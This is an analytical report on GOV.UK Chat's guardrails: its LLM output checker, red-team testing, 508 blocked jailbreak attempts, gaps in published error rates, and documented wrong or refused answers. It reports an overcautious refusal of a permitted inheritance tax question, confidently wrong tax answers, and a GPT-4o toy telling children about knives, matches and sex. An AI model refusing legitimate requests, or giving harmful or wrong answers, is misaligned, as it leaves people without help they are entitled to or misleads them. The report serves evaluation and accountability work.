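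The draft then goes to the output check, where a language model compares it with a numbered list of rules, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a Government Digital Service page for developers. The model returns "False" if the draft is acceptable, or "True" and the numbers of the rules the draft breaks. Forbidden content includes personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric.

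DSIT's public record describes the checker as "another LLM", but the only language model it names for routing, writing and checking is Claude Sonnet 4, so the check is probably a second call to the same model. If the model misunderstands a tax rule when writing an answer, it may well repeat the mistake when checking it.

### The errors that GDS expected

The Government Digital Service (GDS) decided to add the output check in July 2024, after a red team (testers who deliberately attack a system) exposed problems that the developers did not think they could fix by rewriting the prompt. Its short decision note, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares three designs. Calling the model once for each rule would be flexible and transparent, but slow and expensive. A single call for all the rules would be faster and cheaper, but the complicated prompt might fail. Fine-tuning a model for the task could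 make the checks more accurate, but would take a large set of examples.

The developers chose the single call, which at that time went to OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it had done well in their tests and they had a pilot deadline to meet. They expected both false blocks and misses, and planned to pay particular attention to the false-block rate. They considered misses "acceptable in a closed pilot". That reasoning does not apply to a public service, and GDS's accounts of the later pilots and the launch give no rate for either error.

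### Two pilots and a launch

In the first large pilot of GOV.UK Chat, on the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. The second ran in the GOV.UK app in October 2025. The Government Digital Service had planned for up to 2,000 users over four weeks, but 641 people had access and asked 2,670 questions, according to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

Subject experts and automated tools rated 90% of answers accurate, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many answers that did not meet them still answered part of the question correctly. The system answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, out of every 1,000 in-scope questions, about 792 would get an accurate answer, 88 would get one that did not meet the standards, and 120 would get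 no answer.

Users also made 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots, and the Government Digital Service reports that the guardrails stopped them all. A minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, had already told Parliament that the system prevented every attempt in the October pilot. Her written answer appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

By the 3/n rule, 508 clean results would put the true success rate below about 0.6%. That assumes the attempts were independent, but a few persistent users may have made many of them. GDS does not explain how it identified the attempts. If it counted only questions flagged by its own jailbreak check, it would have missed any attempt that fooled the check. Most pilot users were presumably not skilled attackers, so the result is better evidence about casual attempts than about determined attacks.

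The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the chatbot available to app users on 26 March 2026 without publicising it, and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch, but each has to opt in to the chatbot, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

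### The public record

British central government departments have to publish a record of algorithmic tools like this one. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public bodies to do so, so the council could launch its assistant without publishing one.

DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat, published on 7 October 2025, lists three assessments completed that September: a data protection impact assessment and two security assessments, which were a review under the government's Secure by Design framework and an IT Health Check. It gives their names and dates but not their findings. It does not list a wider assessment of what might happen to people who act on a wrong answer, which is the main subject of ISO/IEC 42005.

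The record lists two risks, the first of which is jailbreaking. GDS had the system tested by the government's AI Security Institute and as part of the IT Health Check. The testers found it resilient overall in both exercises, but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail. Internal tests had already produced jailbreaks, as DSIT acknowledged in 2024.

The second risk is inaccurate answers. In response, GDS tests accuracy, warns users that answers may be wrong, and links every answer to its sources. The list of risks does not include wrongly refused questions or the needs of people who need another language. According to the consumer group Which?, the service does not offer translation because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. That limit is defensible, but it disadvantages some users, and an assessment should include that effect.

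In June 2026, a month after the official launch, the record still showed no update since its publication. It described a four-week test for at most 2,000 people, after which GDS would remove their access. The privacy notice still described a feature for "iOS test users", although the app was also available on Android. GDS had revised its user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat*, in March. GDS may also have revised its assessments for the launch, but the record did not show whether it had.

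By March 2027, the Government Digital Service (GDS) plans to add "agentic answers", in which the model works in repeated steps, and to stream each answer as soon as the first part is ready, according to its *GOV.UK app* roadmap. Streaming would let people start reading sooner. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in the latest tests, and people were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster ones. But GDS also expects to need to redesign some of its guardrails, so the September 2025 security tests would no longer describe the system in use.

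### What an outsider can check

An outsider can learn much more about the design of GOV.UK Chat than about how well its guardrails work:

| Subject | What GDS and DSIT have published | What their record and posts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the checks | Program code and a description of each layer | The prompts and the full list of output rules |
| Accuracy | 90% across all topics | Results for each topic, and how serious the errors were |
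| Refusals | An answer rate of 88% for questions within scope | How many of the other 12% a guardrail blocked by mistake |
| Jailbreaks | 508 attempts, none successful | How GDS counted them, and the testers' full findings |
| Privacy | What the system stores, where and for how long | The text of the data protection impact assessment |

The lack of a refusal figure is a particular problem because the 88% combines faults that need different repairs. A question within scope can go unanswered because the search found nothing useful, the router misread the question, or the output check blocked a good answer.

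The Government Digital Service (GDS) had a sound reason for withholding the prompts when it made the code public in January 2025. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2025) explains that GDS's tests had shown that seeing the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage, and that the prompts also contained inflammatory examples of what the system should not produce. But security is a weak reason to withhold error rates. An attacker would gain little from learning that the output check wrongly blocks, say, 3% of tax answers, while a charity that advises people on tax could use the figure.

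Outsiders can't easily produce the figures themselves either. The Government Digital Service has published the software that compares the chatbot's answers with expected ones, described in *govuk-chat-evaluation*, but DSIT lists the test questions and ideal answers as private. Anyone who wants an independent check has to download the app and ask questions one at a time.

### Confident answers that were wrong

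The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot common tax questions in May 2026. Some answers were good. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income and mentioned other reasons someone might have to file.

When the testers asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot said no. But the tax rules generally treat a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a large sum. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) puts accuracy on tax below the official 90%, though from a much smaller sample. The difference still matters because tax was one of the subjects people asked about most after the soft launch, and an average across all topics could hide a higher error rate on it.

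Outsiders can't tell where the capital gains answer went wrong. The search may have missed the rule on gifts, or Claude may have had the right passage and misapplied it. In either case, the output check passed the draft. Published descriptions of that check mention advice, tone, quality and several kinds of forbidden content, but no step that splits an answer into claims and compares each with the source. Such a step might have caught a claim that the source contradicted, but it would not have caught an error caused by the search missing the rule.

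Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a consultancy's commentary on the launch, describes another failure, found in tests of the chatbot reported by The Times. One question was what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot replied that they would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. Eligibility ends when expected adjusted net income exceeds £100,000, so a little savings interest could make this parent ineligible, but the chatbot neither mentioned the threshold nor asked about other income.

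GOV.UK Chat can ask a clarifying question when a user's wording is ambiguous. Here the wording was clear, but the system didn't have enough information about the parent. A rule could require every answer about tax-free childcare to state the £100,000 limit, and code could check that it does. GDS avoids fixes aimed at specific questions because the service covers too many topics to maintain them. The council's assistant would cover only a few benefits, so its officers could write a similar rule for each important threshold.

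Assessors could have foreseen both errors without predicting the exact questions, by identifying the subjects on which one missing condition reverses the answer and testing those more heavily than the rest. There was also an earlier warning. Tech Monitor recounts that Portugal's justice ministry launched a chatbot for simple legal questions in 2023, and that it struggled when a BBC reporter asked whether a married person under 18 could set up a company.

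Where a condition appears in an answer also matters. LITRG's testers said they had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they would have to repay their winter fuel payment. The answer began with a plain "No", although the £35,000 limit applies to total income, not just pensions. It later suggested checking against the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but a hurried reader might stop at the first line, and streaming the answer would make this more likely.

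### An ordinary question that got no answer

Which? had the opposite problem when its writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and the chatbot refused several times to answer. On the third attempt, the chatbot said its response did not meet the service's content guidelines because it might be unclear or misleading or might amount to professional advice. The writer rephrased the question as the chatbot suggested but still got no answer.

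GDS chose this limit because its system must not give tax advice. But GOV.UK has public guidance on inheritance tax allowances and gifts, which the chatbot could have summarised without recommending anything. The third message suggests that the output check blocked a draft the model had already written. If so, this was probably a false block, although GDS might argue that the check correctly applied a deliberately strict rule.

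The chatbot withheld this general information about inheritance tax, yet gave a definite and wrong answer about capital gains tax in response to the question about the sister's house. "How do I reduce" sounds like a request for advice, while "will tax be due" sounds like a request for a fact, even though a wrong answer to the second could cost the user more. These two questions alone suggest, but cannot establish, that the checks respond more to how a question sounds than to the consequences of an error. GDS had identified false blocks as a problem in July 2024, but the public record still did not list them among the risks.

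### Accurate compared with what

These errors don't prove that the Government Digital Service (GDS) should have kept the service closed, because people who can't use it may ask a general chatbot instead. GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than widely used chatbots on questions about government. Research by the Open Data Institute found that general chatbots mostly answered such questions accurately but got some badly wrong. Their accuracy also dropped when the researchers made them answer more briefly, so deployers that want short replies for phone screens may also lose accuracy.

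Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, went further and told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". Public Sector Network objects that this compares a chatbot's answer with a whole service. A helpline adviser can ask about other income, check the caller's records, admit to being unsure or pass the call to a specialist. The objection is good but doesn't settle the matter, because helplines also make mistakes and many callers have to wait. GDS is working on a way to hand users over to departmental staff, which would remove much of the difference.

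### Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

To deal with the remaining errors, GOV.UK Chat asks users to check its answers. Before their first question, users see three screens explaining what the service is for, that AI can make mistakes, and how the Government Digital Service (GDS) uses the conversation, according to GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). Every answer includes links. GDS reports that users appreciated these features, but its summary of the pilots does not give the number of people who opened the links or who noticed an error after doing so.

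The warnings also affect who pays for a wrong answer. According to Which?, someone who follows one still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC may have to honour its incorrect advice, but only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. Which? thinks this defence is unlikely to succeed because the app repeatedly tells people to check.

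In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees, over a wrong answer from the chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, read in the answer that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the answer included a link to the page that explained this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

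Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Either way, no check stopped it from giving an answer that contradicted the page it linked to. An assessment should have caught this easily, because passengers often ask about fares and refunds, and a tester could have compared each answer with the airline's published policy.

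The ruling does not bind British courts, and a claim against an airline is very different from a dispute over tax. GOV.UK Chat also warns its users much more prominently, although these warnings do not correct wrong answers.

### A general-purpose model inside a toy

The American consumer group PIRG tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the company FoloToy had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for its yearly toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). The bear told testers where to find knives and matches and explained how to light a match. In longer conversations, it discussed sexual practices in detail. FoloToy suspended sales after the report, and OpenAI cut off the company's access for breaking its policies.

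An adult can reasonably ask a general-purpose model how to light a match, so the provider's safety training would not necessarily prevent an answer. FoloToy gave the model to small children, so it was responsible for adding an output check with a policy written for their age. Any checks it had let these answers through. OpenAI could enforce its usage policies by withdrawing access, but did so only after outsiders had found the problem.

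This failure was easier to foresee than GOV.UK Chat's, because the intended users were children and almost any assessment would have begun by considering them. The tests would also have needed to last as long as a child's play session, because PIRG found that the safeguards in AI toys weakened as conversations went on. A tester who asked each question in a new conversation could have missed the worst answers.
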